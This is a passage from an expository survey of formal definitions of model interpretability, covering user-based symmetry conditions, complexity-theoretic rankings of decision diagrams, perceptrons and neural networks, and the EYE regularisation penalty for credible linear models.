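To apply this definition, someone has to write down A. A person might see a 4 as two strokes that cross, or as one stroke and a plus sign, or might recognise it at once without noticing any parts. Pan and Zhang concluded that the possible processes may be infinite in number, that nobody can describe the space they belong to, and that too little is known about human cognition to put it into formulas. Their method therefore relies on asking users instead. It trains a network one layer at a time, shows a user what each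 unit responds to, and keeps the units the user finds meaningful. This may produce networks that are easier to follow, but the user's answers don't measure δ or u, so nobody has checked whether the finished network satisfies the definition.

### Translate first or predict first

A person and a model may use different terms for the same things. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, therefore add a translation between the two. Their example is a function that takes two numbers and returns one. The objects are digits, zeros and ones, some of them red. A user learns that the first number stands for "is a one", the second for "is red" and the output for "is even". From the input (0, 0), there are two routes to an answer:

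- run the function, which returns 1, and translate this as "even";
- translate (0, 0) as "not a one, not red", and work out that the digit is even.

With m for the model, h for the user's reasoning and τ for the translation, the function is interpretable to the user if the routes always meet:

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

Barbiero and colleagues call this inference equivariance, and they call the function partially interpretable if the routes give the same result for only some inputs. Partial interpretability in this sense is close to Pan and Zhang's degree u.

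In this example the user works out the answer from their own knowledge of arithmetic, so interpretability could again be confused with agreement. A follow-up paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), removes this confusion by representing the user with a set of "mental models", meaning all the functions the user can reason with. The condition then requires that one of these functions reproduce the model's outputs. The user doesn't have to believe the outputs, so a doctor could have an accurate mental model of a faulty program.

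Barbiero and colleagues accept that, in principle, any function is interpretable, since one "only" has to find a suitable τ and h. An unrestricted translation could turn each input into the statement "the model will return 1" or "the model will return 0", leaving the user only to read it out. Even a translation that gives the right answers can get meanings wrong. In another of their examples, a model has a variable labelled "unum", Latin for "one", that is active for zeros, and a variable labelled "nulla" that is active for ones. If the translation swaps the labels as well, every prediction is correct, and the user can't tell from the predictions that the labels mean the opposite of what they seem to.

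### A hundred pixels

A condition that holds for past cases may not hold for new ones. The published table for the digit example has three rows, none for a red digit, so the function might do something unexpected on one. Strictly, someone has to check every possible input. An image of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion checks per second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years. Both papers mistakenly compare the number of versions to the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰. An image of 17 by 17 pixels would have more possible versions than that, but checking every version is impractical at either size.

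A user who knows the form of a model can need far fewer examples to predict its output. If the user already knows that the score is a weighted sum of the 100 pixels, 101 images are enough to find the constant and every weight: a blank one, and 100 that each have a single pixel turned on. The size of the input therefore matters less than what the user knows about the model beforehand.

The 2026 position paper concludes that a user's ability to predict the outputs is "essential (but not enough)". It proposes four conditions, which it calls symmetries. Each describes something that stays the same under a change, as a circle does when rotated.

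| Condition | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | One of the user's mental models gives the same outputs, after translation | A model that no function in the user's repertoire can match |
| Information invariance | A much smaller set of variables keeps everything relevant to the output | Attributions to raw features, which do not guarantee such a set |
| Concept-closure invariance | Those variables mean the same to the model and the user | A decision tree that splits on single pixels |
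| Structural invariance | The output depends on the variables in a form the user can reason about | A deep network that combines the variables in an arbitrary way |

Information invariance is meant to make the checking feasible. If ten yes-or-no variables carry all the relevant information about an image, the table has 1,024 rows instead of 2¹⁰⁰. If X is the input, Z the smaller set of variables and Y the output, Z must contain as much information about Y as X does. The entropy of Z, a measure of how much it can vary, must also be much less than that of X, written H(Z) ≪ H(X). The condition sets no threshold for "much less", so two people could disagree about whether 500 variables are few enough, just as they could about Lipton's "reasonable time".

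To define shared meaning, the position paper treats a concept as a set of labels paired with a set of objects, where the objects are exactly those that have all the labels, and the labels are exactly those that all the objects share. A translation is sound if it preserves this pairing. Translating "black" as the French "noir" is sound because both words apply to the same objects, but translating it as "un" ("one") is not, because "un" need not apply to a black object.

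The small table covers only the step from concepts to output. A user who knows how the model rates a red digit can predict the rating once the model has classified the digit as red. But the user can't use the table to predict whether the model will classify a new image as red, and there are still 2¹⁰⁰ or more images on which it could get this wrong. Reducing the table has moved the hard part of the check to the step from pixels to concepts.

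### A student, a researcher and XOR

The example that Barbiero and colleagues use for structural invariance is XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their model gives the probability of a "yes" by passing this score through the logistic curve:

α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β

The part in brackets equals 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. They imagine a student who can reason only with weighted sums, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and a researcher who can also handle a bend in the line, which the term a₃ × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) adds. This term is zero unless both inputs are 1.

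With α = 4 and β = −2, the student has to use 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 to match the model on the first three rows below, and this determines the student's answer on the last row. The researcher can use the same sum but subtract 8 when both inputs are 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Model | Student | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
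| 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.12 |

No other choice of weights helps. In any weighted sum, the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the model, the first pair adds up to 2β and the second to 2α + 2β. These totals are equal only if α is zero, in which case the model ignores its inputs. The description of the two people therefore implies that the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

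This description of the student is doubtful. A real student could memorise four rows in a minute, whatever functions they had studied. And if the student already has the concept "the inputs differ", written as d, then the weighted sum 4d − 2 reproduces the model exactly. Whether the model is interpretable to the student therefore depends on which concepts we say the student has.

Structural invariance alone would also lead to the opposite mistake of accepting the intensive-care regression with 1,040 features. The regression is a weighted sum, a form the student can reason with, but working out one prediction by hand takes hours. The requirement of few variables has to exclude it, and that requirement has no threshold.

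The position paper also calls a model uninterpretable if it lacks a structure that its field requires, such as predicted risk that never falls as a given measurement rises. This requirement may have more to do with credibility than with interpretability.

### The Standard Interpretable Model

By June 2026, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) had changed the list to three symmetries, and a person's ability to predict the outputs was no longer a separate condition. The user, who may be a human or another system, now consists of a vocabulary, a way of scoring how well each word applies to an object, and a class of formulas for combining those scores.

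Under the new rule on meaning, a model only has to preserve the order of the user's scores. If a user gives two objects scores of −0.9 and 0.8 for "red", a model that cubes the scores gets −0.729 and 0.512, which preserves the order. A model that squares them gets 0.81 and 0.64, which reverses the order, so "red" doesn't have the same meaning in that model as it does for the user.

Another symmetry requires the output to depend only on the shared concepts. The violation score for this symmetry uses gradients, which give the direction in the model's input or internal representation along which a quantity changes fastest. Suppose the concepts cover z₁ and z₂, but not z₃. The output z₁ + z₂ changes only in directions the concepts cover, so its violation score is 0. The output z₁ + z₂ + z₃ also changes with z₃. Its gradient is (1, 1, 1), and the concepts account for two-thirds of the gradient's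 squared length, so the violation score is the remaining 1/3.

The remaining symmetry uses a differential equation to restrict how concepts combine. For example, if the user can reason only about linear formulas, the second derivatives must be zero, which rules out exponentials. But a linear formula with 500 terms also satisfies this condition, just as one with two terms does.

These conditions are precise enough to be added to training as penalties or built into the model's architecture. In a small experiment, an ordinary network came closest to the "human" scores on average but put more pairs in the wrong order than networks trained or built to respect the ranking. So a low average error does not guarantee the right order. The experiment provides no evidence about people, because Barbiero and colleagues assigned the "human" scores at random.

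A test of "red" came closer to real use because it checked the step from pixels to concepts, which a small table leaves out. The researchers made a series of images of a digit, each redder than the last, and asked two vision-language models, Moondream2 and Qwen2, which image in a pair was redder. For a third model, CLIP, they compared each image numerically with the word "red". The three models disagreed in most cases and often got the order wrong. Moondream2 and Qwen2 could change their answers when the same two images were swapped. The researchers recovered the order perfectly when they used Moondream2's image encoder to find each image's nearest match in a reference series and sorted by those matches. The encoder therefore contained the information, but the model's answers did not reflect it.

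### What the language-model tests measured

Barbiero and colleagues then asked whether a language model's output depends on its stated reasoning. They prompted Qwen2.5 for a prediction and a chain of thought, and measured how far the directions that change the prediction lie within those that change the chain of thought. A score of 0 means complete dependence and 1 means none. The scores were consistently above 0.8, and they concluded that the information used to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) was largely independent of the written reasoning.

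They ran a similar test on Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs that routes its computation through concepts. They included the roughly 33,000 concepts trained with labels and left out another 101,000 trained without them. The violation fell below 0.1 once they counted the 500 or so most active labelled concepts, about 1.5 per cent of those with labels. For speed, they measured a concept-based internal state, which determines the next token, rather than the prediction itself.

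The score depends on how many directions an explanation covers as well as on what it contains. If the output varies along r independent directions and the explanation along at most k of them, the violation defined in the paper cannot fall below 1 − k/r. An explanation with few directions will score badly even if every one of them matters. The test also uses very small changes, so it could miss a sentence of reasoning that matters as a whole but has little effect when changed slightly. The Qwen2.5 result is evidence against treating a chain of thought as a full account of the computation, but it does not show that a reader would fail to predict the answer from the chain of thought.

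A good score also does not show that a reader would succeed. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that 500 concepts are hard for a person to inspect or combine. When they switched off all but the 16 most active, the output depended on exactly those 16, but the model predicted less well, and they do not recommend using it that way. They also report that language models built to satisfy the symmetries performed as well as equivalent opaque ones. If so, the constraints need not reduce accuracy, but this does not show whether people can follow the resulting models.

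### Who describes the user?

These definitions are formal in the sense that two people who start from the same description of the user will reach the same verdict, but none of them supplies that description. The position paper states that the properties of the user's mental models "are assumed to be given". The June paper notes that researchers have no direct access to a person's concepts and can realistically collect only rankings of a finite set of objects. Pan and Zhang gave up on writing down the human system for much the same reason. So most of the vagueness in "understandable to a human" is now in the description of what the human knows and can do.

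Defining interpretability in terms of a user still helps, because claims about a user can be tested. If two researchers disagree about whether cardiologists can follow a certain decision tree, they can give some cardiologists the tree, a time limit and new patients, and count the correct predictions. Training the cardiologists might change the result even if the tree stays the same, which seems right for a property that depends on the user. Barbiero and colleagues regard the explicit reference to a user as their reply to those who think a universal definition is impossible. But this reply depends on describing the user accurately. A researcher who assumes a user able to reason about any linear formula can call a model with thousands of weights interpretable without testing whether real users can predict its outputs.

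Prediction may also be the wrong requirement for some readers. The pneumonia team could hardly have simulated several hundred rules, but they only had to understand one to see that the model was unsafe to use for admissions.

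## Can interpretability be defined by how hard a model is to explain?

One formal definition of interpretability does not refer to a user. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) call one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its decisions with less computation. They wanted to know whether common beliefs, such as that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, have a counterpart in the mathematics of computation.

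### Three questions about one patient

Suppose a model rates pneumonia patients from four yes-or-no features, each coded as 1 or 0: over 65 (a), low blood pressure (b), low blood oxygen (o) and asthma (s). It predicts high risk when

a + 2b + o − s ≥ 2

This is a perceptron, a weighted sum with a cut-off. The negative weight is modelled on the asthma pattern in the real records. One patient is over 65 and has low blood pressure, normal oxygen and no asthma. This patient's score is 3, so the model predicts high risk. Barceló and colleagues define three main questions, or "explainability queries", that someone could ask about it.

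- *Minimum change*: how few features must change to flip the prediction? Here the answer is one, because with normal blood pressure the score would be 1.
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: what is the smallest set of this patient's features that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are? Low blood pressure isn't enough, since a younger patient with normal oxygen and asthma would score only 1. Low blood pressure and age over 65 are enough together, because the score can't then fall below 2.
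- *Counting completions*: if we fix some features, how many ways of filling in the rest give a high-risk prediction? With only low blood pressure fixed, seven of the eight ways do. If all eight are equally likely, the probability of a high-risk prediction is 7/8.

Anyone can check these answers by going through all 16 possible patients. With 46 yes-or-no features there would be about 70 trillion, so a computer would need a faster method than checking each one.

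For a perceptron, finding a minimum change or a sufficient reason takes little more computation than sorting a list. The computer works out how strongly each feature supports the prediction: 2 for low blood pressure, 1 for age and 1 for the absence of asthma, while normal oxygen counts against it. To flip the prediction, it changes features in order, starting with the one that supports the prediction most. To guarantee the prediction, it fixes features in the same order until even the worst values of the others can't bring the score below the cut-off.

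### What counts as hard

A problem is in P if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer can check a "yes" that quickly, given the right evidence. Minimum change is in NP even for neural networks, because the evidence is an altered patient, and running the network on that patient shows whether the prediction flips. A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is complete for it.

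The class coNP is like NP, except that the evidence supports a "no" answer instead of a "yes". Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer could get instant answers to NP problems. #P contains problems of counting solutions.

Researchers believe that all of these go beyond P, but no one has published a proof that P and NP differ. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a blog post, describes P = NP informally as the idea that "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable". In late November, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, still treated a solution as hypothetical. If P and NP were equal, every ranking below would collapse, except those that involve counting.

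With these classes, Barceló and colleagues can state their definition. For a query Q, models of type C₁ are strictly more c-interpretable than models of type C₂ (the c is for complexity) if

- answering Q for C₁ is in a complexity class K₁,
- answering Q for C₂ is hard for a complexity class K₂, and
- K₁ is strictly smaller than K₂.

### Which models come out ahead

Barceló and colleagues compared perceptrons with multilayer perceptrons (neural networks with hidden layers) and with free binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram is like a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, and no path through it tests the same feature twice.

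| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The results support the belief that tree-like models are more interpretable than neural networks, since decision diagrams do better in every row. They support the same belief about linear models, except on counting. But they don't settle whether trees or linear models are more interpretable, because perceptrons do better on minimum sufficient reasons and decision diagrams do better on counting.

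In a decision tree, each path from top to bottom covers a separate group of patients, so a computer can count completions by adding up the groups that end in "high risk". A path also gives a sufficient reason, but perhaps not the smallest. For example, if a tree asks about age first and then asks the same blood pressure question on both branches, with the same results, blood pressure alone determines the prediction, although every path also includes age. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed set of features is sufficient, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of features. Deciding whether there is a sufficient reason of at most a given size is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees.

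The perceptron's weakness at counting matters less than it appears to from the table. Barceló and colleagues proved that the count takes polynomial time if the weights are whole numbers of modest size, and that a fast method can approximate it to any desired accuracy whatever the weights. A doctor would hardly care whether the true share was 87.5 or 87.4 per cent. Under standard assumptions, multilayer networks allow neither fast exact counting, even with modest whole-number weights, nor fast approximation.

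The networks also predictably came last. A multilayer network can imitate any perceptron or decision diagram without being much larger, so the hardest questions about networks are at least as hard as the hardest questions about the other two. The theorems show that they are strictly harder for most queries.

These complexity classes don't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the problems are already hard with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer theory that treats the size of the change as a separate, small quantity. They proved that networks with 6 layers are strictly more c-interpretable than networks with 36 layers on the minimum-change problem, if the weights have few digits and another unproved assumption holds. This fits the belief that depth makes networks harder to interpret, but it doesn't establish whether networks with 6 layers are more c-interpretable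 than networks with 7.

### One patient or every patient

A hospital deciding whether to adopt a model may want to know which features it ever uses, and not only why it rated one patient as it did. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that settles the prediction for every possible patient, so that the remaining features never matter. The complexity of finding the smallest set changes as follows:

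| Model | For one patient | For every patient |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | P |
| Perceptrons | P | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

So perceptrons are easier to explain than decision diagrams when the question is about one patient. When it is about all patients, they are harder to explain than decision diagrams and no easier than multilayer networks.

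Decision diagrams and networks benefit because a single patient can have exponentially many sufficient reasons from which nothing can be removed, while a model has only one such global set, made up of every feature that ever matters. For perceptrons, finding those features is difficult. Suppose the weights are 30, 50, 70 and 1, and the cut-off is 100. The last feature can affect a decision only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 99, and no combination does. If the first weight were 29 instead of 30, one combination would (29 + 70). With 46 features, there could be about 35 trillion sums to consider. The weights of a linear model show how each feature moves the score, but learning whether a feature ever changes a decision may take a long search.

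The ranking can also disappear. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes the global question so that the chosen features need only preserve predictions with a certain probability, on average over a fixed dataset. A computer can start with all the features and discard them one by one until discarding another would take the average below the target. This works because discarding a feature never raises the average. The method takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, so by this measure neural networks are no harder to explain than decision trees.

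The same method can fail for a single patient. In the four-feature example, 7/8 of patients with low blood pressure get a high-risk prediction, but only 3/4 of those who also have normal oxygen do. Discarding the oxygen feature would therefore raise the probability, so the method gives no reliable point at which to stop. Bassan and colleagues proved that the single-patient version remains NP-hard for neural networks, even on a fixed dataset.

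### Leaving out impossible patients

The queries in the 2020 paper cover every combination of features, including impossible ones such as a pregnant man. An explanation may therefore include a feature only to rule out a patient who could not exist. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) adds a second model, a detector that classifies inputs as realistic or unrealistic, and ignores the unrealistic ones, which can shorten an explanation. In the four-feature example, low blood pressure would be a sufficient reason by itself if the detector rejected the one exception, a younger patient with low blood pressure, normal oxygen and asthma.

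The drawback is that the computer now has to reason about the detector too. Amir and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a query about the two models together is at least as hard as the same query about the detector alone. Detectors are often complex, since it can be harder to learn what realistic patients look like than to sort them into high and low risk. If the detector is a neural network, decision trees and perceptrons lose their whole advantage over networks, because even for them minimum change becomes NP-complete, minimum sufficient reason Σ₂ᵖ-complete and counting #P-complete.

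A simpler detector makes minimum change easier to query for decision trees but not for perceptrons. Attaching a copy of one decision tree to each leaf of another produces a single tree, so a tree with a tree as its detector is still easy to query. Two perceptrons generally can't be combined into one, and minimum change is NP-complete for a perceptron with a perceptron as its detector.

This weakens the support for the common beliefs. Doctors would presumably want explanations about possible patients, and for those explanations the advantage of simple models depends on the detector.

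### Age in years or in bands

Additive models, which apply a separate function to each feature and add up the results, are generally considered readable. Caruana and colleagues' 2015 pneumonia model is close to this type but also has terms for some pairs of features. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found that the complexity of explaining such models depends on what values the features can take. They compared models built from smooth curves with models in which each feature has its own small neural network. Their queries included minimum change and redundancy (whether a feature never affects the decision).

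| Values of each feature | Minimum change, smooth curves | Minimum change, neural networks | Redundancy, smooth curves | Redundancy, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short fixed list | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| A wide discrete range | P | NP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Continuous | P | NP-complete | P | coNP-complete |

To find the minimum change, the computer has to calculate how much each feature can raise or lower the score. If age comes in five bands, it can try all five. If age is continuous and its effect is a smooth curve, it can use calculus to find the highest and lowest points. But the curve of a neural network with a single input can have a huge number of bends, and finding its highest point may take a long search.

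Checking whether a feature is redundant is instead easier with continuous inputs, because they can produce totals that yes-or-no inputs can't. With weights of 30, 50 and 70, for example, yes-or-no features can't add up to 99, but features that take any value between 0 and 1 can. If the inputs are continuous and the curves are smooth, the computer only has to check whether the feature's own curve is zero everywhere.

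For an ordinary neural network, minimum change is NP-complete in all three settings. So an additive network is more c-interpretable than an ordinary one when age is recorded in bands, but not when it is recorded in years. A doctor reading a chart of risk by age would probably find ten bars about as easy to follow as a curve, so this difference seems unlikely to have much to do with human understanding.

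How hard a model is to explain also depends on the form of its output. A feature's Shapley value, a popular kind of attribution, is the average change in the output when that feature is revealed, taken over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. For an additive model made of smooth curves, with independent features, a computer can find Shapley values in polynomial time if the output is the model's score. If the output is "high risk" or "low risk", the problem is #P-complete, because the features' effects no longer add up once a cut-off is applied to the score.

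### Easy for a computer

Complexity theory lets researchers compare types of models without surveying anyone, and the proofs cover every model of a type. The explanations are also true of the model by definition, because a set of features is a sufficient reason only if no change to the other features can alter the prediction. This answers Lipton's complaint about whether post-hoc explanations are correct.

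But an answer that a computer finds quickly may be useless to a person. For example, a perceptron with 999,999 yes-or-no features might predict "yes" when most of them are 1. The definition counts this model as easy to explain because a computer can find a minimum sufficient reason almost at once, but that reason will always contain 500,000 features.

Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, avoid this result by defining interpretability by the size of explanations instead of the effort of finding them. By their definition, a type of model is interpretable if there is a fixed number k such that every decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features. Among the commonly used types, only decision trees of small, fixed depth qualify. Linear models fail, as the million-feature example shows. They also proved that when k is 3, all of a model's decisions can be explained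 with at most 54 different sets of features. This definition seems closer to human understanding, but someone still has to choose a limit for k, which presumably depends on the reader.

An ensemble, which combines the votes of several models, can also be easy to read but computationally hard to explain, or the reverse. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that even two linear models voting together are computationally hard to explain, for all five types of explanation they studied. Most of the same problems take polynomial time for an ensemble with a small, fixed number of decision trees, however deep, so they recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. But a person might well prefer reading two short lists of weights to reading three trees with thousands of branches each. Bassan and colleagues distinguish computational interpretability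 from the more common emphasis on human understanding.

The definition also can't rank individual models, because complexity describes how effort grows as models get larger, and one model has a fixed size. You can answer any question about a neural network with four yes-or-no inputs by running it at most 16 times, even though neural networks in general are hard to explain. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only the worst case, and cases in practice are often easier. Researchers have explained tree-based models of moderate size with SAT solvers, programs that search for solutions to a standard NP-complete problem. A hospital choosing between two models would learn more by timing the queries on both.

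It is also unclear how much agreement with common beliefs proves. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a study of how far a formal notion matches folk wisdom, and do not claim to have found the right definition. If, as Lipton argued, the belief about linear models and deep networks is true only in some senses, a definition that reproduces it may capture only one of those senses. Experiments with people would be more convincing. Bassan, Huang and Katz cite some in which sufficient reasons and minimum changes helped people predict a model's behavior better than additive attributions did. These experiments are a reason to care about the queries, but they don't show that models are easier to understand when a computer can answer the queries faster.

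### Does this prove Lipton right?

The reversals support Lipton's view that "interpretable" has no single meaning. Under the usual complexity assumptions, decision diagrams are provably more interpretable than perceptrons for one query and less interpretable for another. Lipton proposed that researchers state which definition they are using, and c-interpretability requires this because comparing models involves naming a query.

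Barceló and colleagues wrote that a more robust definition would not depend on specific queries, and left finding one to future work. Some queries are related, though. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel proved that if every decision has a sufficient reason of at most k features, then changing at most k features is always enough to flip a decision, unless the model gives every input the same prediction. The reverse doesn't hold. In a model that predicts "yes" when an even number of features are 1, changing any one feature flips the decision, but a sufficient reason has to include all the features.

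Another approach is to consider many queries at once. In *ExplAIner*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) accept that no single kind of explanation is best for all users, models or applications, and offer a language in which users can write their own queries. They prove that a computer can answer any given query with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver if it can quickly check whether a given set of features already settles the prediction. According to the 2020 results, decision diagrams and perceptrons meet this condition, while multilayer networks don't unless P = NP. The condition therefore comes close to separating simple models from networks in general, without forcing a choice between trees and linear models.

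The line still depends on which questions the language allows. Arenas and colleagues also studied an earlier language, FOIL, and proved that some of its queries are extremely hard to answer even for decision trees. Even trees become hard to explain if the language allows enough questions, so someone has to choose the language, just as they would otherwise have had to choose the query.

And all these queries concern a trained model's outputs, which are only part of what Lipton had in mind. They don't measure whether the features mean anything to a reader. The intensive-care regression is linear, so a computer could quickly find the smallest input change that would flip one of its diagnoses, but that change might be to an engineered feature that means little to a doctor.

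## How has credibility been defined formally?

Even if a computer can answer questions about a model quickly and a doctor can read all its weights, the model can still look wrong because it relies on features that doctors don't associate with the disease. Wang and colleagues defined credibility to address this problem. They restricted the definition to linear models, called it a first attempt, and admitted that it is "a subjective matter".

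Other researchers use "credibility" differently. *Trust but Verify* (2020) assigns credibility to individual predictions instead of to whole models. *Learning credible deep neural networks with rationale regularization* is closer in aim, since it trains neural networks to give explanations that match features highlighted by experts.

### Two conditions

Experts begin by marking some features as known, meaning that they know or believe them to matter for the outcome. Wang and colleagues then call a linear model credible if it meets two conditions:

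- *Structure:* within a group of correlated features that are relevant to the outcome, the weights are dense on the known features and sparse on the rest.
- *Performance:* the model predicts about as well as linear models trained with other regularisation penalties.

K is the set of known features, and C is a group of correlated, relevant features. The weights on K ∩ C must be dense, meaning that the known features in C generally have non-zero weights. The weights on C \ K must be sparse, meaning that few of the other features in C have non-zero weights.

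Suppose two blood tests, urea nitrogen and creatinine, are correlated with each other and with a third feature, whether staff ordered a kidney scan. If the experts marked only the blood tests as known, a credible model gives weight to both tests and little or none to the scan. If the experts marked none of the three, the model should rely on as few of them as possible.

The structure condition doesn't apply to a group that contributes nothing to the predictions, so experts can't force a useless feature into the model by listing it. The performance condition is meant to keep the model from sacrificing accuracy to agree with experts.

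By a strict standard, the definition is only partly formal. It doesn't specify how strongly features must correlate to form a group, or how many non-zero weights are too many. Wang and colleagues did adopt a test for the performance condition, which requires that the model's predictions not be statistically significantly worse than those of the best linear model trained with another penalty. But the result depends partly on the amount of test data, because a real loss of accuracy may not be detectable with a small test set. It also depends on which other models the researchers trained.

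### Two identical features

Wang and colleagues designed a new penalty to get a credible model. For example, suppose a model has two identical features, one known with weight k and one unfamiliar with weight u, and the best fit to the data needs a total weight of 3. Every split with k + u = 3 gives the same predictions, so only the penalty determines which split is chosen.

As with any identical features, LASSO is indifferent between the splits without a negative weight, and ridge regression gives each feature 1.5.

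An obvious alternative is to use a ridge penalty for the known features, which keeps them all in the model, and a LASSO penalty for the rest, which pushes them out. Wang and colleagues call this the naive approach. For two features the penalty is

(1 − β)k² + 2β|u|

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two parts. With β = 0.5, this becomes ½k² + |u|. Replacing u with 3 − k gives ½k² − k + 3, which is lowest at k = 1. The naive penalty therefore puts 2 of the 3 units on the unfamiliar feature, which is the opposite of what it was for.

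This happens because squaring makes each extra unit of known weight add more to the penalty than the last. The first unit adds 0.5, the second 1.5 and the third 2.5, while every unit of unfamiliar weight adds 1. Once the known feature has a weight of 1, any further weight adds less to the penalty if it goes on the unfamiliar feature. If the data needed a total weight of 10, the unfamiliar feature would get 9, but if they needed a total of 1, it would get nothing.

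The strength of the penalty, λ, affects how large the weights can grow, so changing λ can reverse the model's preference. Wang and colleagues showed this on simulated data with two identical features. They measured the preference by the logarithm of k/u, which is positive when the known feature has more weight. *Using Expert Interpretation and Reasoning to Guide Model Selection in Machine Learning* (Wang, 2022), a doctoral thesis, gives the full grid of results. With β at 0.6, the logarithm fell from 1.83 to −1.16 as λ fell from 0.1 to 0.01.

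A higher β helps because the known feature keeps the first β/(1 − β) units of weight, or 4 units when β is 0.8. But it also penalises the known features very little compared with the others. In the same experiment, accuracy dropped as low as 88 per cent under strong penalties with β at 0.8 or 1, in settings where accuracy with the new penalty was at least 96 per cent.

### Deriving the EYE penalty

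The new penalty is called EYE, short for "expert yielded estimates". It is designed to keep the one part of the naive penalty that works.

Pairs of k and u with the same naive penalty lie on a curve. When k and u are both positive and β = 0.5, the curve is ½k² + u = c, and its slope is −k. For two identical features, the pairs that fit the data equally well lie on the line k + u = 3, which has a slope of −1. The penalty is smallest where this line is tangent to one of the curves. The slopes are equal there, so k = 1, whatever the total k + u has to be.

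On one of these curves, the point with slope −1 also has u = 0, so all the weight is on the known feature. That curve passes through k = 1 and u = 0, and its equation is k² + 2u = 1. Wang and colleagues kept this curve and discarded the others, replacing them with larger and smaller copies of it. The EYE penalty of any pair of weights is t, the factor by which the curve must grow or shrink to pass through that pair:

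(k/t)² + 2|u|/t = 1

Multiplying by t² and rearranging gives t² − 2|u|t − k² = 0. The positive solution is

t = |u| + √(u² + k²)

Doubling both weights now doubles the penalty, so the preferred split no longer depends on the total. The setting β has also disappeared. A different β would give a curve of the same shape but another size, and a change in λ would cancel the difference. With a total weight of 3, the penalties are:

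| Known weight k | Unfamiliar weight u | LASSO | Ridge | Naive (β = 0.5) | EYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 2.63 | 3.62 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.24 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

EYE is lowest in the first row, so it puts all 3 units on the known feature.

In a model with many features, |u| becomes the sum of the absolute weights on the unfamiliar features, and k² becomes the sum of the squared weights on the known ones. EYE equals twice the LASSO penalty if the experts mark no features as known, and the square root of the ridge penalty if they mark all of them.

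Wang and colleagues proved some of this for linear regression with squared errors. If two features are identical and only one is known, the unfamiliar one gets a weight of exactly zero. If both are known, they get equal weights, and if neither is, the penalty treats them as LASSO would. They also proved that two known features must have close weights if the features are nearly identical and their weights have the same sign. They did not prove that an unfamiliar feature gets zero weight when it is nearly identical to a known one, which is the more common situation in medical records, and relied on experiments for that case.

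### When the features differ

If the two features aren't identical, moving weight from one to the other changes the predictions, so the loss also affects the split. Suppose a two-feature model has all its weight on the known feature. Adding a tiny amount of weight then increases the penalty equally whichever feature receives it. In this simple case, EYE therefore gives the unfamiliar feature some weight if this would reduce the loss by more than adding to the known feature would, and otherwise favours the known one.

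Wang and colleagues intended this. They could have chosen a curve that favoured known features more strongly, but that would have meant assuming in advance that these features are much more relevant than the rest. They wanted to limit the effect of the experts' prejudices if the data did not support them.

With several known features, though, EYE does more than break ties. Adding a little weight to a known feature raises the penalty at a rate equal to that feature's own weight divided by √(u² + k²), and each new known feature makes this denominator larger. If 16 known features have equal weights and the unfamiliar ones have none, adding weight to a known feature raises the penalty only a quarter as fast as adding it to an unfamiliar one. With 264 known features, it raises the penalty about a sixteenth as fast.

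EYE can favour a known feature over a stronger unfamiliar one even if no features are correlated. Suppose three uncorrelated features would have weights of 3, 0.3 and 0.8 without a penalty, and experts know only the first two. At a setting of λ where LASSO subtracts 1 from each weight, stopping at zero, LASSO would give 2, 0 and 0, while EYE would give about 2, 0.2 and 0. EYE keeps the weak known feature and drops the unfamiliar one, which had more than twice the weight without a penalty. Wang later described EYE as penalising the features outside the experts' list "more strictly".

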